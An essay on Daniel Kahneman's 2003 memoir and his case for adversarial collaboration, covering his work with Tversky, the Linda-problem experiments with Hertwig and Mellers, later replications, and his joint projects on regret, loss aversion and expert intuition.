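# Kahneman's "Experiences of Collaborative Research" and the case for adversarial collaboration

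## What Kahneman's 2003 essay says

Adversarial collaboration is joint research by people who disagree. The opponents design a study to test their rival claims, run it themselves or have a colleague they both trust run it, and publish the result together. Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), a psychologist at Princeton, named the practice and hoped to be remembered for it. *Kahneman in Quotes and Reflections* (Buttliere, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tributes, opens with his wish that "more efficient procedures for the conduct of controversies" would be part of his legacy.

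Kahneman set out the case for adversarial collaboration in *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003), an eight-page memoir in the journal *American Psychologist*. Kahneman wrote it after sharing the Nobel prize in economics with the economist Vernon Smith in October 2002. The research behind Kahneman's half was largely joint work with another Israeli psychologist, Amos Tversky, who could not share the prize because he had died of cancer in 1996. "I feel it is a joint prize," Kahneman said, as Goode (2002) reported in *On Profit, Loss and the Mysteries of the Mind*. Kahneman covered the science separately in a version of the Nobel lecture, published in the same journal in the same month, so the memoir could deal with how the work got done and how people quarrelled over it.

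### The partnerships

Kahneman and Tversky began working together in Jerusalem in 1969, and Kahneman sorts their work into three topics. One was judgment under uncertainty, meaning how people estimate what is likely. Johnson-Laird (2024), in *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky*, gives the example that most people wrongly think a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with *r* than to have *r* as its third letter. They make this mistake because words come to mind more easily by their first letter.

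Kahneman and Tversky next studied decision making. People tend to prefer a sure $900 to a 90% chance of $1,000, but they would rather take a 90% risk of losing $1,000 than accept a sure loss of $900. Expected utility theory, the economists' standard account of rational choice, does not explain the switch. Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a person's current position, with each extra dollar gained or lost mattering a little less than the one before. This led to their third topic, framing. In one experiment, three-quarters of the participants chose a programme that would save 200 people out of 600 over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, more than three-quarters chose the gamble.

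By Johnson-Laird's account, Kahneman and Tversky spent hours posing judgment problems and gambles to each other, then developed theories and experiments around the questions on which they shared the same intuition. They had lunch and then talked through the afternoon. They composed every sentence of a paper together, so a good session produced only a handful of sentences. Their 1974 survey of judgment took a year to write. Prospect theory took three years of rewriting and at least twenty versions. In their best period, which lasted a little over ten years, they produced eight papers.

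Kahneman gave several explanations of why this worked. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that he and Tversky discussed every disagreement until they had resolved it to "mutual satisfaction". He told Big Think that neither man dismissed the other's remarks out of hand, because each assumed there might be something in them, not because they were being polite. A third explanation was that they knew different things. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, quote a 2014 interview in which he said that Tversky had enormous respect for utility theory and that his own lack of that respect let him see problems Tversky could not. Prospect theory, for example, began when Kahneman read a textbook that Tversky had co-written and was puzzled that its graphs plotted utility against a person's total wealth, while its gambles were all stated as gains and losses.

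The partners disagreed a lot, and their disagreements were useful before anything reached a journal. But this depended on their friendship. Johnson-Laird reports that they had a tacit agreement not to debunk each other's ideas, and that the magic went when a third person joined them, because the two then began to compete. Anyone who wants opponents to work this way has to find a substitute for that affection.

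The regular sessions ended after 1978, when Kahneman moved to Vancouver and Tversky was at Stanford. Kahneman's next partner in the memoir is the economist Richard Thaler, and he credits their collaboration with a part in the development of behavioral economics, the application of psychology to economic problems. Starmer and Sugden quote him as saying that if the field had a founding father it was Thaler, and they note that in the published version of the Nobel lecture he described economists, including Thaler, as having drawn him and Tversky into the conversation. Thaler was also a friend, but he came from a different discipline. Economists at the time assumed rational, selfish agents with fixed tastes, and Kahneman's training as a psychologist had taught him not to believe any of this.

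### The case against critique and reply

Kahneman then turns from collaboration to controversy. Social science journals usually handle a dispute by publishing a critique of a paper, its authors' reply and the critic's rejoinder. Kahneman calls controversy "a waste of effort" in a passage that the psychologist Lee Jussim reprints in *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange with Clark and Ferguson. He takes some pride in never having written a paper as an attack on someone else's work, and he thinks the time he put into a few replies and rejoinders would have been better spent on almost anything else.

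Kahneman thought such exchanges were a waste partly because of what critics choose to attack. He made this argument most fully much later, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture for the online magazine Edge. Critics, he said, commonly summarise the other side's position as a caricature, refute the weakest argument in the caricature, and declare the whole position destroyed. If he is right, the exchange leaves the strongest form of the position untested, and the reader is no closer to knowing whether it is true.

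Kahneman thought he and Tversky had suffered from something like this. In an interview with Thaler for the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, he recalled that readers of the 1974 survey took a narrow paper for a sweeping one. Some accused him and Tversky of denying that emotions or other people influence behaviour, because the paper did not mention them. They had left these influences out because they had nothing important to say about them.

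Next the authors reply. In 2003 Kahneman complained that at this stage hardly anyone "ever admits an error or acknowledges learning anything from the other". This follows fairly naturally from the first step, because an author who has been caricatured can truthfully answer that the criticism doesn't apply to their work, without asking whether a better criticism would. The critic can then do the same in the rejoinder. Nothing in the format ends the exchange, either. In the 2022 lecture Kahneman remarked that Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, had published his first critique of the work with Tversky 37 years earlier and was still not done.

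The last part of the argument is about how angry science affects the person writing. In the lecture, Kahneman defined angry science as controversy conducted as a contest in which the aim is to embarrass. "Doing angry science is a demeaning experience," he wrote in 2003, and he said that he always felt diminished by losing his objectivity when he was scoring points. This is partly a complaint about manners, but it is also a claim about reasoning. Someone who is trying to win judges each piece of evidence by its use against the opponent, and stops looking for places where the opponent might be right.

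The evidence for these claims is one man's experience as a participant and reader, and he was not a typical participant. Johnson-Laird writes that criticism made Kahneman angry and that he then felt ashamed of the anger, whereas Tversky's attitude to critics was "bring it on". This was the one difference between them that they never fully reconciled. Kahneman eventually adopted a policy of not answering hostile papers and not reviewing manuscripts that made him angry. According to the 2022 lecture, Tversky thought the policy irresponsible. So the remark about feeling demeaned may reflect Kahneman's temperament more than it reflects journals. But anybody could check the claim that people hardly ever concede by reading a few hundred replies and counting the concessions.

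That claim also causes some difficulty for Kahneman's own remedy. By 2022 he expected even successful adversarial collaborations to "end with few minds changing", and an earlier series of tests with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had changed neither of their minds. If few people concede under either procedure, the lack of concessions is no reason to prefer one to the other. The case for joint research has to rest on the other arguments for it, which are that it should make caricature harder, produce new evidence, and leave people better able to think about that evidence.

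### What Kahneman asks of editors

Kahneman had published a procedure for adversarial collaboration in 2001, before the memoir, along with the results of a joint study with an opponent, Ralph Hertwig. In his introduction to Kahneman's Edge lecture, John Brockman quotes a definition of adversarial collaboration as "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint ...", intended as a substitute for critique, reply and rejoinder.

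Kahneman told Big Think that opponents who are friends can run the experiments together and write up the results in two voices, so that neither has to accept the other's interpretation. Where relations are tense, an arbiter may have to run the experiment. The two sides can also write one article without an experiment, settling first what they agree on and then what they dispute. He recommended the same thing in the interview with Thaler, where he called the idea that a paper's authors should all agree "nonsensical".

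In the 2003 memoir he hopes that such variants will become standard, and he looks to journal editors to bring this about. He writes that editors could easily require critics of published work, and the people they criticise, to make "a good-faith effort to explore differences constructively". This is a modest demand, since the parties would not have to reach agreement or even collect data. Editors are well placed to make it because they decide whether the critique appears. At present a critic can publish an attack without ever speaking to its target, who can usually publish a reply, but Kahneman's rule would require the two to talk first.

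He believed that this small change in editorial policy would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". He seems to have meant that later researchers could build on the results of a dispute. After a conventional exchange, a researcher who comes to the dispute ten years later finds three papers, each of which describes the others as mistaken, and has to work out alone what the parties disagreed about. A joint paper gives that researcher a statement, signed by both sides, of what they accept, what they still dispute and, if they ran a study, what they found. The researcher can start from that statement even if neither opponent changed their mind.

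### Jussim's objection

Jussim responds bluntly to the passage on controversy, writing that the best way to correct the record is to attempt to correct it. He considers the obvious answer, that anyone who thinks a finding is wrong should do a study to show it, and says that this sometimes works and sometimes does not.

Jussim's example is a review of research on political conservatism by the psychologist John Jost and colleagues, which makes several claims he thinks are false. He says later studies refuted two of them by finding that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased and that conservatives are generally happier. These two cases seem to support Kahneman's preference for research over argument.

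The other two claims are harder to deal with in that way. One was that conservatives "rationalize" inequality. Jussim says the studies behind it showed only that conservatives accept inequality more readily. Accepting something is different from talking oneself into accepting it, so the evidence did not support the conclusion even if every study was sound. Jussim allows that somebody might devise an experiment on rationalization, though he knew of none. But readers can see without that experiment that the inference fails, and it is useful for someone to say so in print. The remaining claim was that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because, after taking power, they tried to keep it and so defended the status quo. Jussim replies that this definition makes every revolutionary a conservative once the revolution succeeds. No study could settle this disagreement, because it is about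 what the word "conservative" should mean.

This seems correct as far as it goes, and it means that the sentence about waste is too strong. Some errors lie in definitions or in the step from evidence to conclusion, and a short published correction is the easiest way to deal with them. If every scientist followed Kahneman's personal policy, many such errors would go uncorrected. Presumably that is close to what Tversky meant by irresponsible. Kahneman himself later described a controversy that was not wasted. In the 2022 lecture he said that psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers failed to reproduce a number of famous results, was bitter, and that one eminent psychologist had called the replicators "methodological terrorists". He also said that it had been great for the field and had led to the best decade for research methods in his lifetime. The replicators did bring new data,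 so this was more than an exchange of sarcasm, but it was certainly a controversy.

The example of Stalin and Castro also counts against Jussim. He states the definition in his own words, calls it "whackadoodle", and moves on. A reader of his post cannot tell whether Jost and colleagues would recognise the definition as theirs, which is the weakness Kahneman complained of in published critiques. They might say that resistance to change was only one element in their account, or that they had offered the dictators as a marginal case. A joint article would have had to begin with a wording of the definition that both sides accepted. Agreeing on that wording takes no experiment, and it might have shortened the argument considerably.

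Jussim supports the proposal itself. He quotes Kahneman's request to journal editors and writes, "I totally agree with this." He has also taken part in such a collaboration. After Robert McCrae and colleagues found in 2005 that national stereotypes were wholly inaccurate, McCrae invited Jussim, who had published evidence that many stereotypes are accurate, to work with him. They produced three papers. Two found high accuracy in stereotypes about sex and age, and the third confirmed McCrae's result about nations. They were studying how well people's beliefs matched measurable facts, which is the kind of question a joint study can answer.

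Chris Ferguson, a Stetson University psychologist in the same exchange, likes the idea but doubts that it can be made compulsory. He says that scholars in some fields have worked hard to destroy each other, and that expecting them to give up several years to the stress of working together is a fantasy. One could force them, but he is not sure that would be right. In his experience, these projects go best between people who like each other and are curious about whether they are wrong. Jussim replies that Ferguson has described a practical difficulty, which is no argument against the principle.

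Practical difficulties matter a good deal for a compulsory rule, however, and Kahneman's wording allows for them. He asked editors to require a good-faith effort. A critic who has approached the author and tried but failed to agree on a statement of the disputed claim has made that effort, and can still publish the correction alone.

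## The rules and their first test: the Linda problem

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the joint study that accompanied Kahneman's published procedure. Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, had worked with Gigerenzer. Barbara Mellers of Ohio State University was the arbiter, the trusted colleague who referees such a project and usually collects the data. The article contains three experiments and eight suggestions for conducting an adversarial collaboration.

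### The dispute about Linda

Tversky and Kahneman devised the Linda problem in the early 1980s. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. Two of the statements were that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a 2020 review by the psychologist Katya Tentori, 80 to 90% of the original participants ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

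They cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, this conjunction rule is P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Psychologists call it a conjunction effect when people judge "A and B" more probable or more frequent than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance to a type, which they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda is a bit more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller, whom she doesn't resemble at all.

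Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that errors of this kind shrink or disappear when the question asks for frequencies. In a later study, he and Hertwig asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. The conjunction effect disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky had also found that frequencies reduced the effect, but they thought this was because people who see both categories together can notice that one contains the other. So in 1996 they used a between-subjects design, in which different groups answered different versions of the question and nobody had to compare "bank tellers" with "bank tellers and active feminists". The group that judged the longer phrase gave higher numbers, so the effect persisted even when the question asked for frequencies.

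Hertwig replied that "and" is ambiguous. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues to the party" means two sets of people, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If some participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way, they were counting women who were one or the other, and a high number was not a mistake. He tested this in Munich with three groups of 30 students, who made estimates about 1,000 women like Linda. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When Hertwig changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was only 125, so the clearer wording removed the effect. Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked, unprompted, which meaning it had.

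Kahneman conceded that "and" could be ambiguous, but he did not believe that the participants in the 1996 study had misread it. He thought "who are" worked by pushing people to think about a subset. Hertwig then suggested "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to rule out the "or" reading as well. Kahneman accepted this wording and made a prediction they could test, that the conjunction effect would come back.

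### The eight suggestions

Kahneman wrote the original protocol, and the three authors revised it after the experiments in light of what had gone wrong. Mellers and colleagues mention "mishaps" without describing them, and say the suggestions would have improved their experience. The experiments therefore did not test the finished list they published in 2001. The rules, in summary, are as follows.

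1. Anyone tempted to write a critique, or to run an experiment to refute a recent paper, should consider proposing joint research first. This is the alternative to the journal exchanges that Kahneman thought a waste. If the theories are far apart, or the two laboratories work very differently, the participants should consider asking an arbiter to settle disagreements that they cannot settle themselves.
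2. The participants agree on the details of a first study. They try to identify results that would change their minds, at least somewhat, and say how they would interpret results that go against them. The arbiter records all this, because people later disagree about what they had said.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication whose design both accept. Otherwise they could spend the whole project arguing about whether the earlier result was real.
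4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. People who dislike a result tend to become very inventive about it (Kahneman later joked that they seem to gain 15 IQ points). An extra experiment puts the new explanation to a test, and the limit of one stops the process from going on forever.
5. All participants are authors of a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and the opponents write separate discussions if they still disagree. The arbiter enforces a length agreed beforehand, so that neither side can swamp the other, and an author with more to say can tell readers in a footnote where to find it.
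6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating. The article must then explain what happened. Without this rule, a participant who disliked the results could suppress them by walking out.
7. The work and the writing keep to deadlines set in advance, since "delay is likely to breed discord".
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that requests for major revisions may be impossible to meet. An article like this is a negotiated text, and a reviewer's demands could reopen the negotiation.

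The arbiter's right to publish without one of the opponents is the strictest of these rules and probably does the most to make the others credible. The rule asking people to name results that would change their minds is harder to enforce. The 2001 article reports what each man predicted, but it does not mention any result that either had said would change his mind.

### Three experiments

All three experiments were between-subjects. Participants read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a category. They did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. The unlikely category for him was "Republicans" and the likely one was "artists". The experiments differed mainly in their filler items, the extra categories participants estimated alongside the one being tested.

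| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one filler item) | Experiment 2 (no filler items) | Experiment 3 (five filler items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group size | 108 | 96 | 40 |
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
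| James: with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

In the first experiment, Ohio State undergraduates answered the questions as part of a take-home questionnaire. Hertwig's prediction failed for the Linda problem, since "and are" produced as large a conjunction effect as "and". Hertwig and Kahneman had both expected "who are" to remove the effect, but it persisted, with "bank tellers who are feminists" averaging 34.6. The effect also persisted, as Kahneman had predicted, for "feminist bank tellers", which has no connecting word to misread and averaged 32.3.

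But the James story showed no conjunction effect with any wording, which counted against Kahneman's position. After seeing the results, the authors proposed two possible explanations. The first was that participants thought feminists much more common than bank tellers among people like Linda (58.1 against 24.6), while for James the gap between artists and Republicans was only 12.1 points. The authors also suspected the filler items. James's filler was "unemployed", which participants rated at 55.3, higher than artists, and a highly rated filler seemed to bring the other estimates closer together.

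Hertwig removed the filler items in his follow-up. Another set of Ohio State undergraduates, paid a dollar each, judged one category per story. This time, "and" still produced a conjunction effect for Linda, James, and a third character called Bill, but "and are" did not. Hertwig had predicted this result for the first experiment. Kahneman wrote that it "came as a complete surprise to me".

Kahneman's explanation was that people who judge a single category examine its wording, whereas a filler item makes them compare categories, which favours judging by resemblance. For his follow-up, he proposed five filler items and asked participants, Berkeley students answering in class, to rank the categories before estimating numbers. The effect returned for both stories and both phrases.

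Each man's follow-up therefore came out in his favour. The two experiments were still useful, because together they suggested that filler items affect whether "and are" works, which neither man had expected. But the third experiment changed the number of filler items, the instructions and the university all at once, so it cannot show which change brought the effect back. Its groups were also small. The gap between "bank tellers" and "and are" for Linda was 8.5 points, which is only just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, based on the published standard errors.

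### What each man concluded

The opponents agreed that filler items encourage comparison and that comparison makes conjunction effects more likely. Participants' estimates gave them some further evidence for this. About two-thirds of participants in the first experiment gave estimates that added up to 100, compared with a third in Munich, although nobody had told them to do so. In both studies, the effect was more common among people whose estimates added up to 100. This may be why the phrase "who are" removed the effect in Munich but not in Ohio.

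Hertwig thought the filler items were distorting the estimates. Between the second and third experiments, the figure for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the figure for "and are" hardly moved. On his reading, the conjunction effect reappeared because the baseline dropped, and an experimenter could produce or remove it by choosing different fillers. He also distrusted between-subjects designs in general, because no participant judges both categories and so none contradicts themselves. He conceded that ambiguity seemed to have mattered less in the first and third experiments, and that it was only one cause of the effect.

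Kahneman said that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation. That is fair for the first, where the groups were large and the two phrases gave almost identical averages, but the third was too small to rule out a moderate difference. For the second experiment, he still held that judging one item alone encourages slow, analytic thought. He admitted that he had thought of this after seeing the data, and he listed ways to test it. If he was right, distracting participants or putting them in a good mood should bring the effect back. He conceded that the experiments had shown some conditions under which people override the representativeness heuristic, and that there might be more to discover.

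The authors say they still disagreed when the project ended. They judged it a success anyway, because it had produced surprising results and testable hypotheses, and because they had learned more and enjoyed themselves more than they would have in an exchange of replies.

### Later tests

One of Kahneman's suggestions was to ask people to show how they read "and" by marking a diagram of two overlapping circles. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, did this without him. Of 59 participants who estimated "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded both whole circles, so they had counted everyone who was either. Their average estimate was 59 out of 100. The other 45 shaded only the overlap and averaged 10, which was not significantly different from the 7 that a separate group gave for bank tellers. The entire conjunction effect came from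 the quarter of participants who shaded both circles. This strongly supports Hertwig's original argument, at least for that phrase and without filler items.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, had already taken a different approach, testing whether people who understand "and" correctly still make the error. In one task, which Hertwig and colleagues describe in detail, participants imagined 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians and picked the most numerous of three groups: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, and those with blond hair but not blue eyes. The "and" joins two features of one person, so participants are unlikely to read it as "or". The third option also discourages them from taking "blond hair" to mean "blond hair without blue eyes". Still, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes. Further questions indicated that most participants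 knew that anyone with both features had blond hair.

Hertwig and colleagues replied that choosing the largest group is a form of ranking, and that people usually rank things that don't overlap. They instead asked 76 German speakers to estimate the size of each group, and 83% gave a lower estimate for the group with both blond hair and blue eyes than for the blond-haired group or the blue-eyed group. This supports the view that the form of the question matters a great deal, but it does less to explain why people who understood "and" made the error when they had to choose.

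The argument then returned to the format Kahneman disliked, the formal reply. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) described two new experiments that used Hertwig's own procedure for checking how people read "and", and reported that the results flatly contradicted his. In a 2020 review, Tentori concluded that the early error rates were somewhat inflated but that the error is real, and that a well-chosen and carefully worded problem can still produce it in more than half of judgments. Tentori was a party to the dispute, so her verdict is not neutral, but her review covers safeguards against several kinds of misreading, and the error persisted despite all of them.

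The closest check on the 2001 experiments is *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021). They preregistered the study, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. They recruited 1,032 people online and used the original Linda and James stories without filler items, so their design most resembled the 2001 experiment in which Hertwig's prediction had succeeded.

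The earlier result did not replicate. For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 19.6 for the one worded with "and are". Both phrases produced a conjunction effect of about half a standard deviation, with almost no difference between them. Kahneman had predicted this before the 2001 experiments. But the result also counts against the explanation he gave afterward, under which participants who judged a single category on its own should have noticed what "and are" implied. Both men's closing statements seem to have tried to explain a finding that may have been a fluke, or peculiar to those students. An arbiter and a joint design do not protect against this, though a larger sample might have.

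Chandrashekar and colleagues found no conjunction effect for James with either phrase, although in the 2001 study "and" had more than doubled the estimate when there were no fillers. One possible reason is that James does not seem enough like an artist. Participants estimated that 36 in 100 people like him are artists, compared with 58 feminists in 100 people like Linda. Costello and Watts (2016) cite earlier research in which up to 85% of people made the error when one part of the combination was likely and the other unlikely, and as few as 10% did when both were unlikely. So the effect depends heavily on the story, and the Linda story is unusually good at producing it.

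### The 1988 study that came first

The 2001 article called adversarial collaboration a new method. Four months later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published an erratum reporting that Edwin Locke, an American psychologist, had told them the method was good but not new. He had used something similar in 1988 with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The authors apologised to all three.

Latham and Erez disagreed about goal setting at work, as Christopher Castille recounts in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Erez's studies suggested that people commit more to a goal, and perform better, when they have helped to set it, whereas Latham's suggested that taking part made little difference. With Locke as mediator, the two read each other's studies and came up with five differences in procedure that could explain the conflicting results.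 For example, Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups, and half of them had already set their own goals before receiving new ones. Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America. Latham also thought that Erez's tasks seemed less important to the people doing them.

The fifth difference, which did not appear in the published papers, was in the instructions. Latham's experimenters thanked participants for coming, explained who had commissioned the work, and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters told participants only what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

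Latham and Erez designed two experiments each, and research assistants ran them. The group had planned on two in total, with two more if needed, which is close to the allowance for follow-ups in the 2001 list. They concluded that a goal assigned in a friendly, persuasive way works as well as one that people help to set. Most of the other differences had little effect, or affected commitment but not performance, so how politely the experimenters had spoken seems to explain much of the dispute.

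This was a clearer outcome than Hertwig and Kahneman reached, probably because the question was easier. Latham and Erez could look for the cause of the conflict by varying a list of procedures one at a time. Hertwig and Kahneman were arguing about what people think when they read a phrase, which they could only infer from the numbers people wrote down. Even so, the 1988 article did not resolve every disagreement, and each author added a separate commentary. The article also lists the mistakes made in running the experiments, which, as SIOP notes, hardly any journal article does.

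## Kahneman's other joint projects with opponents

Kahneman first tried to settle a disagreement by joint experiment in the early 1980s, a few years before Latham and Erez did the same. His opponent was his wife, Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect involving apparent motion, the illusion of movement people see when one still image replaces another. Most of their experiments worked, but they disagreed about the role of attention in the effect.

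Kahneman told the story in the 2022 lecture. He and Treisman had been invited to speak at a conference in November, and he proposed that they spend the months before it finding out who was right. He would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. They would run it and get that result, but within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory, and he would design another experiment. Eventually she became exasperated and designed a test of his theory. He agreed to the test, the result came out as she had predicted, and he rejected it. They gave their talks, "somehow finessing the disagreement", and took another eight years to publish the work.

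### Why people accept a test and reject its result

Kahneman's 15-point effect is the sudden cleverness that he and Treisman showed in explaining away results they disliked. He thought people were sincere both when they agreed to a test and when they rejected its result. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to what should happen. If the test is a good one, the theory can't produce the unwelcome result without some extra assumption. That assumption is hard to think of, so it is easier to concede provisionally that the result would count against the theory. Once people know the result, they can reason backward from it. They only need a small change to the theory that yields this one result, which is much easier to find. They then believe their only mistake was to think the experiment would prove anything. Kahneman expected theorists in a large set of projects on consciousness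 to break their commitments in the same way.

Kahneman also explained why people want to escape from a test. In his view, people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, so refuting those reasons does little to change their minds. He cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, in which participants guessed which suicide notes were genuine and were told how well they had done. Those told they had done well decided that they were empathetic. They kept this opinion even after the experimenters said that there had been a mix-up and the scores meant nothing.

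Kahneman found the same thing in himself. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had a chapter on behavioral priming, the claim that slight cues change what people do (for example, that thinking about old age makes them walk more slowly). After other researchers discredited much of this work, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result. In an interview for Walker's podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman*, he said that his fixed beliefs were really tastes. He had preferred holistic theories to falsely precise ones since he was 18.

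Kahneman also preferred certain methods, and admitted in the lecture that he took experiments seriously as challenges only if they were done his way, preferably between subjects. The Linda experiments therefore met his standard of evidence better than they met Hertwig's.

### Regret and duration

Kahneman's next dispute was about regret. Suppose John kept his shares in company A, while Tom sold shares in company B to buy A, and both learn that they would have been $100,000 better off with B. Kahneman had published the claim that Tom, who acted, will feel more regret than John. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec then found that old people spend much more time regretting things they did not do than things they did. Kahneman replied that regret about not having acted is wistful and almost pleasant.

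The three of them tested this reply in three studies of the emotions that go with each kind of regret, published as *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998). They reported that regrets about actions mainly involve "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets about inaction involve wistfulness, as Kahneman had argued, but also despair, which supported Gilovich and Medvec's view that such regrets can be troublesome. The article credits each side with being partly right, whereas Kahneman said in 2022 that "everyone was wrong". By either account, both sides had to give up something. Kahneman's reply had started as one of his own 15-point explanations, and the studies turned it into a testable claim and refuted half of it.

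The next dispute was much less friendly. In the lecture, Kahneman described a "very aggressive comment" that two people he had considered friends wrote on a paper of his about how people evaluate experiences. He proposed an adversarial collaboration, but they declined, one of them saying that a controversy would be more interesting. So he wrote a snide reply. The day before it was due, he wrote to them that the exchange would hurt all their reputations and suggested writing a joint article instead. They accepted and ended up on civil terms with him.

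He did not name the two, but his account fits a dispute with the behavioral economists Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein about duration neglect. This is Kahneman's claim that when people judge an experience as a whole, they largely ignore how long it lasted and go by its most intense moment and its end. On this view, a patient might remember a long painful procedure as no worse than a short one. In *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) explained that the standard economic model of how people value experiences over time implies that duration should matter. They questioned how far Kahneman's findings generalise and what the findings imply about how people ought to judge.

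Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein then replied with *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), which set out what they had learned from the research and discussed what remained in dispute. It reported no new experiment. Such a comment is close to the minimum that Kahneman later asked editors to require. This one worked even though the critics had refused a fuller collaboration, probably in part because everyone had a reputation to lose.

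### Is money spent a loss?

After the Linda study, Kahneman ran an experiment with the British economists Ian Bateman, Alistair Munro, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. They wanted to explain why people usually demand more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. This gap complicates surveys that put a money value on things without a market price, because the answer depends on which way the researchers ask. Kahneman's general explanation was loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Someone who sells a mug experiences giving it up as a loss, but it was not obvious whether a buyer also experiences spending money as a loss, or only as forgoing the other things the money could have bought.

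Suppose someone would be equally happy to receive a mug or $6, and that losses weigh twice as much as gains for her. As a seller, she would want $12 for the mug. As a buyer, she would pay up to $6 if she thinks of the price as a gain forgone, but only $3 if she thinks of it as a loss, because each dollar she spends then counts double. Researchers can therefore learn how buyers think of the price by comparing what people will pay for an item with the sum they would choose instead of receiving it free.

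Each side had already run an experiment, Kahneman with Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, and the British group with Bruce Rhodes. The opponents' 2003 working paper, *Is there loss aversion in buying?*, explains that both experiments had contradicted the standard theory of consumer choice but supported slightly different alternatives. Kahneman had argued that people do not feel ordinary spending as a loss, and the British group thought that they do.

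Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2005), in *Testing competing models of loss aversion*, concluded that the results were "broadly consistent" with the view that people treat money they spend as a loss, which favoured the British side. In the abstract of the working paper two years earlier, they had also admitted that the results "do not decisively resolve the question in dispute". They left this out of the journal abstract, so a reader who saw only that version would think the question closer to settled than they had first said.

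### Gary Klein and expert intuition

The collaboration Kahneman found most satisfying involved no experiment. It was with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work. Klein's early research was on fire commanders, who usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and moved on to another only if they could not make the first one work. Kahneman had the opposite formative experience as a young man, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He continued to feel certain even after seeing those results.

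Kahneman invited Klein to work out when experts' intuitions deserve trust. In Kahneman and Klein (2009), *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation reminds experts of patterns they have stored in memory. This produces skill only when three conditions hold.

- The situation must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably go with what happens next.
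- The expert must have had long practice with it.
- Feedback must be quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet these conditions, and some of them detected infections in infants before blood tests did. Stock pickers can't meet them, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A situation can be regular and still uncertain. In poker, for instance, good players lose many hands, but their skill helps them win over time.

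Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. He presumably felt very confident, and Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. They also agreed that an expert may meet the conditions in one task but not in another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced.

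Kahneman and Klein even found common ground on algorithms, a contentious subject between their two camps. In a review of 136 studies comparing human judgment with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the formulas did better in about half and the humans in only eight. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to formulas being better at detecting weak cues and using them consistently, where people are erratic, rather than to experts being inept. They still disagreed about the practical problems of introducing formulas, which Kahneman saw as obstacles to overcome and Klein saw as reasons to doubt the formulas' value.

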